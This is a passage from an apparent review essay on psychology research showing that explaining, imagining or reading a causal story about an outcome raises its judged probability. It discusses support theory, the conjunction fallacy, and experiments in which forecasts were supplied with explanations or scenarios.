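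Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and their answers were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. Perhaps imagining the outcome is enough and the reasons add nothing. But each experiment had fewer than a hundred students, so a modest extra effect of explaining could easily have gone unnoticed. Levi and Pryor (1987), in *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events*, took up the same distinction between imagining outcomes and imagining reasons for them. If imagining the outcome is enough, a photograph of grounded planes published with a forecast could sway people as much as four paragraphs about fuel and loans.

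The effect also occurs when people make forecasts about themselves. Sherman, Skov, Hervitz and Stock (1981) asked people to explain their hypothetical success on an anagram task they had yet to do. Afterwards, these people thought they were more likely to succeed.

### How far the estimates move

Hirt and Markman's own experiments had larger samples and included groups that gave no explanation. In the first, 307 Indiana University students read files on one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, which included their answers to four dilemmas. Each firefighter had chosen the risky option twice and the cautious option twice, so the files showed no link between taking risks and doing well.

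Then 101 of the students each explained why one of three claims might be true: risk-takers make better firefighters, they make worse ones, or risk-taking makes no difference. A control group did maths problems instead. The remaining students explained two of the claims in turn, to test a remedy. Everyone then rated their own belief on a scale from 1 to 13, where 7 meant no relationship and higher numbers meant that risk-takers do better. They also estimated the correlation, said how confident they were, and wrote down their reasons.

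| What the students explained | Belief (1–13) | Estimated correlation | Confidence (1–13) | Possible relationships mentioned in their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 0.32 | 7.6 | 1.55 |
| Risk-takers do worse | 5.9 | −0.17 | 7.4 | 1.39 |
| No relationship | 8.1 | 0.29 | 8.0 | 1.21 |
| Risk-takers do better | 10.1 | 0.65 | 8.3 | 1.25 |

Explaining a link moved beliefs by about two points in either direction. People who had read identical files came to opposite conclusions and were about equally sure of them, and the small differences in confidence could easily be chance. Students who had explained a single relationship also considered fewer alternatives, mentioning 1.29 possible relationships on average, against 1.55 in the control group. Two of the harms described earlier, a shifted estimate and fewer alternatives, occurred together without a clear rise in confidence.

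Participants in the firefighter task judged a general pattern. In Hirt and Markman's second experiment, 548 students at the University of Wisconsin forecast the result of an invented football match between two high-school teams, Norwood and Medway. They received a page of statistics, injury reports and past scores for both teams. Some students then imagined that one team had won, either narrowly or convincingly, and explained why. The forecast combined the predicted score with a rating on a scale from "Norwood will definitely win" to "Medway will definitely win".

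Students who explained a convincing Medway win favoured Medway more than the control group did, by nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Explaining a convincing Norwood win moved forecasts about 0.4 of a standard deviation towards Norwood. Explaining a narrow win had smaller effects, about 0.3 for Medway and 0.1 for Norwood, and with roughly 43 students in a group, neither was distinguishable from chance. The effect therefore seems to depend on how decisive a win students explained, as well as on which team they wrote about.

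### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

It is hard to say what someone should believe after explaining an outcome. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, avoided this problem by giving people evidence and then telling them that all of it was invented. Someone who learns this should return to what they believed before seeing the evidence.

They used firefighters too, and this time the two cases did show a pattern. In one version the successful firefighter had made the riskier choices, and in the other the more cautious ones. The second of their two experiments had 60 Stanford undergraduates in six groups of ten. Only some wrote an explanation of the pattern. The experimenters then told most of them that both cases were fictitious, and asked what they personally believed about firefighters.

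For one question, students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. Among students who still thought the cases were real, the two versions produced answers 81 percentage points apart. The gap was 36 points among students who had learned that the cases were fictitious and had written no explanation, and 68 points among those who had learned this after writing one. Retracting the evidence therefore removed more than half of the gap when students had only read the cases, but only about a sixth when they had explained them.

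The results for the other questions were less consistent. When the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters take risks in general, writing an explanation made no significant difference. Among those who had seen the risk-taker succeed, it made almost no difference (39.0 points with an explanation and 39.5 without). The effect is clear when all three measures are combined, but it comes from a sample of only 40 people.

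Each student had searched for reasons on only one side, chosen by random assignment, and apparently failed to allow for that. They were like the hired arguer from the first section, but with themselves as the audience. One could defend them because their reasons may have been true regardless of the two retracted cases. A student explaining why bold firefighters succeed might recall that a person trapped in a burning house can't wait for a cautious rescuer. But students in the other condition could recall something equally true about reckless firefighters who endanger their crews. One student who had seen the pattern favouring risk even warned the experimenters about the opposite condition, saying "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

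Anderson and colleagues also looked at what the students wrote. Some gave a general cause, such as the dangers of the job, while others merely restated that the better firefighter had made riskier choices. In the first experiment, in which every student wrote an explanation, those who gave a general cause held on to the belief more firmly, as one would expect if people can keep believing a causal story without the evidence that prompted it. In the second experiment the correlation was weak and not significant, so this part of the argument has less support than the rest.

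### A week later, and in what people do

The effect can last beyond the session. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 experiment in which Anderson found that people were still more confident in theories they had explained a week earlier. The effect could therefore still matter when someone who writes a risk assessment attends a meeting about it a week later. The experiment provides little evidence about forecasts that people use for months while news keeps arriving.

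Explaining and imagining an outcome may also change behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper) describes an experiment on cable television by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982). Homeowners who had imagined watching cable television and enjoying its benefits were more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance. However, imagining a pleasant evening may make people want the service more, whether or not it changes how likely they think they are to buy it.

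Hirt and Markman also list the anagram study among those in which the task affected later behaviour. If explaining a success helps people succeed, their higher estimate may be partly correct. Someone who explains how an airline could fail has no such influence on its lender. So neither result is much evidence of whether an inflated probability for an event people can't influence would change a decision.

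### When the effect shrinks or reverses

Explaining or imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In a study by Sherman and colleagues, people who imagined having the symptoms of a disease thought they were more likely to catch it than people who only read the description, provided the symptoms were easy to imagine. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, trying to imagine them lowered the estimate. This fits the availability heuristic, the idea that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it.

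Difficulty in writing a causal story is therefore a warning, which people seem to heed. People who are handed a finished story don't get that warning, because someone else has already struggled to write it or a machine has produced it without visible difficulty.

Forming an opinion beforehand can also reduce the effect of explaining an outcome. In an experiment with football matches, Sherman, Zehner, Johnson and Hirt (1983) told some people to memorise the facts about the teams and others to form an impression of the match. Explaining a win hardly swayed those who had formed an impression, although they still remembered more facts in favour of the team whose win they had explained. Hirt and Sherman (1985) found that forming an impression reduced the effect only for people who knew a lot about football, and only when the information fitted easily with what they already knew.

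People can resist the effect of explaining an outcome and still forecast badly. Markman and Hirt (2002), in *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, recruited 150 students, some of them fans of the Notre Dame or Miami college football teams and some fans of neither. All read about a real game between the two teams that was a couple of weeks away. Some imagined and explained a win by one side before making a forecast. Explaining a win moved the non-fans' forecasts towards that team. The fans were biased towards their own team in every condition, so what they had explained barely affected their forecasts.

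Even among the non-fans, the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. Explaining a Notre Dame win had a significant effect (p = 0.025). For a Miami win, Markman and Hirt report p = 0.05, but the p-value calculated from their test statistic is about 0.06. Each group had about 17 students, so both results correspond to a shift of about 0.7 of a standard deviation. That is larger than any effect in the Norwood and Medway experiment, which had more than twice as many students per group. Significant effects in small groups tend to be large, because smaller differences don't reach significance.

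### How far to trust these experiments

Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. The studies agree across questions about patients, elections, football and firefighters, but a review of published experiments leaves out unpublished failures. The experiments also overlap a good deal. Hirt and Markman took their firefighter materials from Anderson and their football match from Hirt and Sherman's 1985 study. Nearly all the participants were American undergraduates, often earning course credit.

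Some of the designs also favoured a large effect. In both football experiments that Hirt and Markman worked on together, they told everyone to memorise the facts because, they say, the effect is particularly strong under that instruction. This is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but it makes the results a poor guide to what happens when someone reads up on an airline to decide whether to book a ticket.

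Students might also have guessed the experiment's aim. Being asked to explain a Miami win is a fairly strong hint, and a student might follow it to please the experimenter, or might reasonably assume the experimenter knows something about Miami. Several results count against this explanation. If Carroll's students were trying to please, they should have predicted a better season record as well as the bowl game. In Hirt and Markman's football experiment, students who explained two different wins by the same team shifted their predictions less than those who explained one convincing win, even though they got the hint twice. Anderson and colleagues collected answers anonymously and told people to report their own beliefs. Guessing probably doesn't account for the whole effect, though it may have enlarged it.

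The control groups weren't entirely neutral either. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that people judge an outcome more likely just because someone has specified it. A question such as "Will the airline stop flying this year?" may therefore raise estimates before anyone explains anything. An experiment that compares people who explained the outcome with people who only answered the question would measure the additional effect of explaining.

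In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) registered their hypothesis in advance and found little effect. They showed 112 online workers, and later 166 psychology students, descriptions of four published studies, such as one on whether early television exposure delays language. One group explained how a certain result could have come about, without knowing that it was the real one. A second group learned the real result and explained it, and a third read the result with a ready-made explanation. The groups' ratings of how likely the result was to be replicated differed significantly in only one of eight comparisons, and in that one the group given the ready-made explanation didn't give the highest rating.

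This is weaker evidence against the explanation effect than it may seem. The first group had also explained the real result, so there was no group without an explanation. Everyone also had to explain a different result before giving their ratings, which Munnich and colleagues suspect removed the bias. Their experiments do show that the effect isn't strong enough to appear regardless of what else people are asked to do.

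A more basic problem is that most of these experiments measured belief on scales such as "Norwood will definitely win" to "Medway will definitely win". A shift of half a standard deviation on that scale might mean 5 percentage points or 20, so it can't be converted into a Brier score. Accuracy would be hard to judge anyway, because the invented teams never played and each real event gave only one result. The participants also started from their own uncertain estimates instead of a forecaster's 30%, and such estimates are presumably easier to move than a number from a forecaster with a good record.

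*Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation* (Kirshner, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments that used a task with known probabilities. People estimated where balls would land after falling through a machine that sends most of them towards the middle, and some people first pictured balls dropping. The task involved no causal story, so the experiments are relevant to imagining an outcome rather than explaining one.

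People who had pictured the balls gave higher estimates than the control group for places near the centre and lower estimates for the edges. In the first experiment this arguably made them more accurate, because the control group had spread its estimates too widely. Kirshner then changed the machine so that the balls landed more evenly. Picturing the balls again shifted estimates towards the centre, but now the control group was well calibrated and the people who had pictured the balls expected too many in the middle. In the third experiment people pictured several different outcomes, and the more those outcomes varied, the less their estimates shifted towards the centre.

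## Why would explaining one outcome crowd out the others?

Psychologists agree more about the explanation effect than about its cause. Most of their theories hold that after explaining an outcome, a person has many reasons in mind to expect it and few to expect anything else, and doesn't allow for this imbalance when judging how likely the outcome is. The theories differ on where the imbalance comes from, and therefore on whether to expect it in someone who only reads a story.

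### Remembering, imagining and assuming

The most common account relies on the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common events are easy to remember, but it fails when examples are easy to recall for some other reason. As Hirt and Markman describe the account, explaining an outcome makes the arguments for it easier to recall. Someone who has just written about the airline's unpaid loan will think of the loan first when asked for a probability, and may never consider the lender's reasons for being patient.

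If availability were the whole explanation, people's estimates should follow what they remember. But in the 1983 football experiment, when people had formed an impression beforehand, their memories favoured one team while their forecasts hardly moved. A defender of availability could reply that these people had already reached a verdict and recalled it rather than going back to the facts.

Kahneman and Tversky later proposed the simulation heuristic, which covers events that nobody can remember because they haven't happened. A person tries to imagine a path from the present to the outcome, and the easier this is, the more probable the outcome seems. In their best-known example, two men stuck in the same traffic jam miss their flights, one by five minutes and the other by half an hour. People expect the first man to be more upset, presumably because they can easily imagine him catching his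 plane. On this account, an outcome should seem less probable when the path to it is hard to imagine. Sherman and colleagues found this effect for diseases with symptoms that were hard to imagine.

The psychologist Derek Koehler offered a different account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. To explain how the airline might fail, a person has to suppose that it does fail and then see how well the evidence fits. Much of the evidence will fit either outcome. The lender's silence, for example, looks like a refusal if the airline is going to collapse, and like a continuing negotiation if it is going to survive. Someone who has supposed only that the airline fails will find that the evidence fits well, and won't notice that it fits survival about equally well. When they then give a probability, they are still partly supposing that the airline fails.

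Koehler's account implies that any task that makes people treat one outcome as true should crowd out the others, even if people produce no reasons for it. Carroll found that explaining an outcome added nothing to the effect of imagining it, which fits Koehler's account but fits the simulation heuristic about as well.

Some later evidence suggests that the problem starts when people think of possibilities, before they judge them. Brockbank and Walker, in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, concluded that explaining changes which hypotheses people come up with, but not how they judge them. This seems to conflict with Koehler's claim that people weigh the evidence differently while they assume an outcome. But Brockbank and Walker studied learning, not forecasting, so both could be right about their own tasks.

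### Support theory and the airline

Koehler and Tversky also developed support theory, which is more exact about the numbers and less specific about what goes on in people's heads. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support, *s*(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

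P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Suppose a reader's support for "the airline stops flying" is 3 and their support for "the airline keeps flying" is 7. The formula gives 3/10, or 30%. The reader then sees a story that describes the loan, the fuel bill and the regulator, and their support for "the airline stops flying" doubles to 6. The formula now gives 6/13, or 46%. The forecaster had already considered all of this when giving 30%, so the fuller description gives the reader no reason to change their estimate.

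The reader in the first section who counted the same evidence twice also ended up at 46%. The results match because the ratio of the two supports works like odds, so doubling one support has the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 2. An experimenter who sees only the 46% can't tell whether the reader treated the story as new evidence or just found the longer description more convincing.

Support theory makes its clearest predictions about unpacking, which means describing an event by listing the ways it could happen. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as an example. "Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" should have at least as much support as plain "homicide", even though they are the same event. Judging the two kinds of homicide separately and adding up the results should give at least as much again:

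*s*(homicide) ≤ *s*(by acquaintance or by stranger) ≤ *s*(by acquaintance) + *s*(by stranger).

The list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or make them give more weight to ones they already knew about.

Unlike a list, a causal story usually describes one way an outcome could happen at length and leaves out the rest, so evidence about unpacking applies to stories only by extension. Unpacking can also make an outcome seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found in 1999 that students gave "death from a natural cause" a lower probability when the description picked out causes with little support than when the phrase stood alone. By the same logic, a far-fetched story about how the airline could collapse might make collapse seem less likely.

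### How the alternatives lose weight

The calculation above left the support for survival at 7. But "the airline keeps flying" is itself a packed description, which covers all four of the routes to survival in the first section, from a loan extension to a government rescue. Koehler and colleagues write the support for a bundle like this as the total support its members would have if the person considered each one separately, multiplied by a discount *w* between 0 and 1. They also propose that the discount gets harsher as the focal outcome gets stronger:

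*w* = 1 − *b* × *s*(A),

where *b* is a positive constant. The idea is that people with a strong candidate in front of them don't bother to go through the others one by one.

This second formula is the part of the theory closest to crowding out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four routes to survival would have a total support of 10 if the reader thought about each one, and that *b* is 0.1.

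| Reader | Support for failure | Discount *w* | Support for survival | Judged chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 3 | 0.7 | 7 | 30% |
| After the story, if the discount stayed the same | 6 | 0.7 | 7 | 46% |
| After the story, with the harsher discount | 6 | 0.4 | 4 | 60% |
| After the story, if the reader considers every route to survival | 6 | 1 | 10 | 38% |

The story raises the estimate by 16 points because failure now has a fuller description, and by another 14 because the routes to survival have faded. A smaller *b* would reduce the second increase. In the last row, even a reader who carefully thinks through all four routes to survival ends up above 30%, compared with 23% without the story, because the story has still doubled the support for failure.

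To test these ideas, Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff about invented university students, each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Each question named one course a student had taken and asked for the probability of one major. The probabilities of the four majors should add up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 people had totals of 100% or less. A discount can produce totals above 100%. If four outcomes have equal support and *w* is 0.5, each one gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 160%.

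The totals were also higher for courses that suit social scientists in general, such as statistics, than for courses that don't, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. When information fits every possibility, it raises the probability people give to whichever one the question names. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, describe the same result for a murder story with five suspects. Information that made all five look more suspicious also raised the total probability of guilt. Similarly, a rationale that dwells on the airline's general turmoil might lead readers to give a higher probability to bankruptcy, a merger or a government rescue, whichever they were asked about.

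Support theory could fit almost anything if researchers derived support from the same probabilities they wanted to explain, so Koehler and colleagues measured support separately. They had another 46 students rate, from 0 to 10, how closely each course was related to each major. The pair statistics and economics scored 8.73, and the pair physics and sociology scored 1.63. The theory fitted the probabilities well when these ratings were used as the measure of support.

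Random error could explain part of the excess, because an estimate that should be 25% has more room to go up than down. But it doesn't obviously explain why totals were higher for statistics than for physics. Inexperience isn't the whole explanation either, since Koehler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which physicians and options traders also gave totals above 100%.

Brenner and Koehler argue that people do not simply favour whatever outcome the question names. When people judge one specific outcome against one other, the two answers usually add up to 100%, and the total exceeds 100% when several outcomes share a single label. However, *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* reports experiments with only two outcomes in which the totals were sometimes above 100% and sometimes below, and it revises the formula so that the outcome named in the question can count differently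 from its rival. The disagreement matters because many published forecasts answer a yes-or-no question.

### Missing branches and extra scenarios

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the classic demonstration that people overlook what a description leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree covered reasons a car might not start, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and, finally, "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

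Another group of mechanics saw the tree with three of the main branches missing. They should have put all the cases from those branches under "all other problems", but they put only about half of them there. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

This is closer to reading a rationale than the explanation experiments are, because participants looked at someone else's account of the causes instead of writing their own. But they were judging why cars fail, not forecasting an event, and the diagram was not a story. Their judgments were also partly defensible, since someone who sees an expert's diagram may reasonably assume that anything it leaves out is rare. Readers may make the same assumption about a language model's list of four reasons why an airline could fail, though the model may have stopped at four only because the prompt asked for a short answer.

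In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, describes a related problem in exercises where experts worked through several possible futures for a country such as Canada. The futures excluded one another, so their probabilities should have added up to 1, but after the exercises they added up to more. The problem was worse among more flexible thinkers, who found it easier to take each scenario seriously. The experts had considered the alternatives, and giving each future its own scenario made it seem more likely. A story probably crowds out other outcomes only when those outcomes have no stories.

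In nearly all of these studies, researchers inferred what people had in mind from the probabilities they gave. Hirt and Markman measured it more directly in their firefighter experiment by counting the possible relationships that students mentioned in their written reasons. They found a real but modest narrowing. However, written reasons may leave out possibilities that a student considered and dismissed.

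Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, also looked at how many causal stories people considered. Those who thought of several judged the focal one less likely than did those who thought of only one. Every theory here would predict this, but the causation could also be reversed, because a person who already finds the first story weak has more reason to look for a second.

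### Rules that hide their exceptions

Explaining can also make people lose track of individual cases. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could sort all ten correctly by memorising the colours. They could also use a rule that Daxes suited cold climates and Kezes suited warm ones. For some people the rule always held, and for others two of the ten vehicles broke it.

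After learning each vehicle's type, half the people explained aloud why it might be that type. The rest said whatever they were thinking. When the rule had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly in 15 rounds, compared with 25% of the others. At the end, explainers were more likely to mention the climate rule and less likely to mention the colours. This is another fairly direct sign of narrowing, although the explainers left out details rather than possible outcomes.

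In the second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten invented individuals often gave to charity. Half explained each person's behaviour while learning, and the other half expected to explain it later. Explaining made no significant difference when age and personality predicted giving perfectly. When those patterns had exceptions, the explainers made more errors, especially on the exceptions. They still made more errors in the fifth and last round, after repeated corrections.

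Williams and colleagues think this happens because a good explanation covers many cases, so people trying to explain something look for a general rule. Someone explaining the airline's likely collapse might settle on "airlines collapse when their lenders lose patience" and pay less attention to the islands that only this airline serves, which its government can't leave without flights. The experiments were about learning categories, not forecasting, and people produced the explanations themselves. Williams and colleagues also point out that ignoring exceptions can help when observations vary a lot, because an odd case can distract people from a pattern that is noisy but real.

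### Someone who only reads

The theories don't all apply equally well to people who read an explanation instead of writing one. Availability requires only that readers remember the story's reasons. Support theory also applies to readers unchanged, since it requires only that the text describe one outcome in detail and the others in a phrase. It's less clear whether the simulation heuristic applies, because readers haven't built the path to the outcome themselves, but a fluent story may make that path feel easy to build. Koehler's temporary assumption depends on how people read, because someone who skims the story or argues with it may never suppose that the collapse happens, as a writer must to explain it.

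The overgeneralisation that Williams and colleagues found seems the least likely to carry over, because it came from people's own search for a rule. A reader could still pick up an overgeneral rule that somebody else wrote.

Some evidence suggests that people are worse at judging how likely an answer is to be right when they are given it than when they come up with it themselves. Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, showed people the outlines of 60 countries with a few facts about each, such as its population, and asked them to name the country and say how likely they were to be right. Other people saw the same clues and the first group's answers, but not its confidence ratings. On average, the first group gave its answers a 38% chance of being right, and the second group gave them 50%. Only 32% were right. The average Brier scores, where lower is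 better, were 0.115 for the first group and 0.208 for the second.

Support theory offers an explanation for this. Someone who settles on Bolivia has probably considered Paraguay first, and still has it in mind when judging how likely Bolivia is. Someone who is shown "Bolivia" compares it only with "some other country". An earlier experiment by Koehler, which Koehler and Harvey summarise, also fits this explanation. People who saw another person's pick for the Best Picture Oscar were more confident in it than the person who had picked it. When everyone had a fixed list of alternatives, the person who had made the pick was more confident.

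Two other results fit the explanation less well. In the country experiment, a third group had to write down an alternative answer before judging the first one, and they were no less confident, at 52%. Perhaps a single alternative produced on demand didn't seem like a serious rival. Koehler's earlier work had also found that people became more confident in their own answers after an unrelated task, as if they had forgotten the alternatives. But Koehler and Harvey found no such change when people answered all 60 questions before going back to rate their answers.

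The gap also depends on the task. When the answers were dates of historical events, it shrank to 43% against 47%, which could easily be chance. People who chose drug doses for simulated patients were more confident than those who watched. Koehler and Harvey suggest that onlookers have fewer alternatives in mind, which raises their confidence, but they may also disagree with the answer, which lowers it. A reader who knows the airline industry well might therefore resist a story that would sway a newcomer.

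These onlookers saw only another person's answer, with no causal story and no forecaster's probability, so the experiment can't show what a story adds. But it suggests a different way to think about the explanation experiments, in which the experimenter gave students a Medway win or a patient's suicide to explain. The students hadn't chosen that outcome after considering others, so in that respect they were more like the reader of a forecast than the forecaster who arrived at 30%.

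## Does reading someone else's story have the same effect as writing one?

Most people who look up a forecast find the story already written. Experiments with ready-made text are therefore a better guide to how these readers react than experiments in which students wrote the explanations. People, not language models, wrote the text in all the experiments below. Some participants made forecasts, and others judged crimes, illnesses or historical claims.

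### A chain of events and its last link

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Relations could break down with or without an invasion, so both events together can't be more likely than a breakdown alone. But the forecasters who read about Poland gave an average of 0.47%, and the others gave 0.14%.

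Other questions produced the same pattern. The figures are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating the average.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
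| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The added text was only a few words long, so the effect doesn't need fluent prose. The difference between 0.14% and 0.47% changes the Brier score by only about 0.00001, but an insurer covering a $1 billion loss would put the expected cost at $4.7 million instead of $1.4 million.

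The causal link seems to matter more than the extra detail. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. In another group, where the age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students ranked several possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman convicted of smuggling by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that stating a cause has this effect when the cause is a reasonable explanation, is fairly likely in itself,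 and wouldn't have occurred to the reader. That would explain why the effect was smaller for oil, since anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will probably think of prices anyway.

Critics have argued that people make such mistakes because of how they read the questions. Someone who sees both "a heart attack" and "a heart attack and over 55" may take the first to mean a heart attack in a younger man. That reading can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each of them saw only one version. They might have taken the longer question to ask how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, but 0.47% would be a surprisingly low answer to that. Tversky and Kahneman think that people had this conditional probability in mind and that it raised their answers.

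They also tested the error without using the word "probability" or joining two events with "and". In a hypothetical bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, 59 people chose which of two colour sequences to bet on. One was red, green, red, red, red, and the other added a green at the end. The shorter sequence wins whenever the longer one does, yet 63% preferred the longer one.

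The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many biases of this kind disappear when questions ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported that counting cases reduces the error. But asking for percentages isn't enough, since 65% of one group of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack.

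A simpler objection to treating the Polish question as evidence of distortion is that the forecasters who read about an invasion may have recognised a serious possibility that the other group overlooked. If so, they were right to give a higher number, and the other group's 0.14% was too low. Neither group had seen a well-informed forecast that already took Poland into account. The experiment shows that reading about a cause can more than triple an estimate, but not that the higher estimate was worse.

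### Evidence told in order

Courtroom research comes closer to the comparison the first section called for, between a story and the same facts without one. In a 1988 experiment, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave mock jurors the evidence from a murder trial. They arranged each side's evidence either in story order, following the events as they happened, or in the order witnesses might give it in court. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of the jurors voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's was.

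Those figures make the effect of a single story look larger than it was, because the two groups differed in the order of both sides' evidence. When both sides used the same kind of order, about 60% voted guilty. Still, reordering the same evidence changed many verdicts, and it seems to have affected jurors' certainty too. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, report that later work by Pennington and Hastie found that better stories had a greater effect on jurors' confidence in their decisions.

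Pennington and Hastie theorize that jurors build their own story from the evidence, and that presenting the evidence in story order makes this easier. Their jurors were therefore doing something between reading a story and writing one. They also had to reach a verdict on a past event. A juror who moves from 45% to 55% sure might change their vote, whereas the same shift would look modest on a probability scale.

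### Explanations printed with a forecast

Researchers who study business forecasting usually measure how persuasive an explanation is by how much people adjust the forecast that comes with it. These adjustments are common, but they don't always improve the forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that management's adjustments at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid lowered the accuracy of statistical forecasts from 65% to 62%. An explanation that persuades people to leave a forecast alone can therefore make them more accurate.

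*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) reports an experiment on a decision support system (DSS), in this case software that supplies forecasts. In the experiment, 116 business students in Ankara saw graphs of 30 share prices. Each graph came with a forecast of the next price, a range meant to contain that price with 95% probability, and an explanation. The students could keep or change the forecast and the range. The explanations were either one or two lines long or four to five, and used either confident words such as "definitely" or tentative ones such as "possibly".

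In one example, the software forecast a price of 3,630 and a range from 2,530 to 4,730. The explanation was that a new government subsidy had pushed the price up too far, and that it would now drop. This was untrue, because Gönül and colleagues had generated the prices artificially and produced the forecasts with a standard formula that extrapolates past figures. These rationales weren't faithful in the sense used earlier, but the students couldn't have known that.

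| Explanation | Forecasts changed | Ranges changed | Average change in the width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42% | 51% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42% | 57% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 45% | 56% | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 41% | 54% | 13.7% |

Neither length nor tone made a significant difference to the forecasts themselves. The students changed the ranges least when the explanation was both long and confident, but this small effect is doubtful. The statistical tests treated 3,480 answers as independent, although each student gave 30 of them, and the results (p-values of 0.02 and 0.03) might not be significant in a test that allowed for this. The last column also counts wider and narrower ranges alike, so it doesn't show whether the students became more or less certain.

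Every student received an explanation, so the experiment can't show the effect of having one. Gönül and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lawrence and colleagues that compared forecasts with and without explanations. People accepted forecasts more readily and were more confident when they came with an explanation. The effects were the same whether the explanation described the forecasting technique or what the forecast meant for the figures in question.

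Acceptance was much more closely related to how helpful people found the explanation. In one class, 47 students also rated every explanation. They changed 27% of the forecasts whose explanations they found helpful and 55% of those whose explanations they found misleading. Gönül and colleagues conclude that an explanation persuades people by being useful. However, the students' opinions of the forecasts could also have influenced their ratings. A student who sees a falling graph and expects a recovery will probably call an explanation for a further drop misleading.

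In this experiment, a persuasive explanation kept people at the number they were given. In the experiments where students explained a football win, a persuasive explanation moved them towards expecting that win. These two effects can't conflict with share prices, because the story and the forecast both point to a drop. They could easily conflict when a forecast gives an airline a 30% chance of failing. A story about its collapse may make the forecaster seem better informed, which is a reason to stay at 30%, but it may also make collapse seem more likely, which would push the reader's estimate higher.

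### Scenarios alongside a forecast

Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, included a group without stories. Everyone saw past figures and a model's forecast. Some people also received a best-case scenario, some a worst-case scenario, some both and some neither. All participants then gave their own forecast, a best case, a worst case and the probability of a surprise, first individually and later in groups.

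*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), a conference presentation, reports that people with scenarios adjusted the model's forecasts less. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports that they were also more confident when they expressed their forecasts as ranges. So a supplied story can bring readers closer to the forecast it accompanies, as Lawrence and colleagues had found for explanations. But the survey *Forecasting* describes a result in which optimistic scenarios led to larger adjustments and more confidence. Both results could be true if optimistic scenarios led to larger adjustments than pessimistic ones but smaller adjustments than no scenario.

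The 2020 presentation also describes a newer experiment in which 118 people saw 18 graphs of demand for mobile phones, each with a model's forecast and one scenario. For one phone, the model forecast sales of 222 units. In the worst-case scenario, three competitors had launched new models at almost the same time, only aggressive promotion was keeping sales up, and a severe downturn would start very soon.

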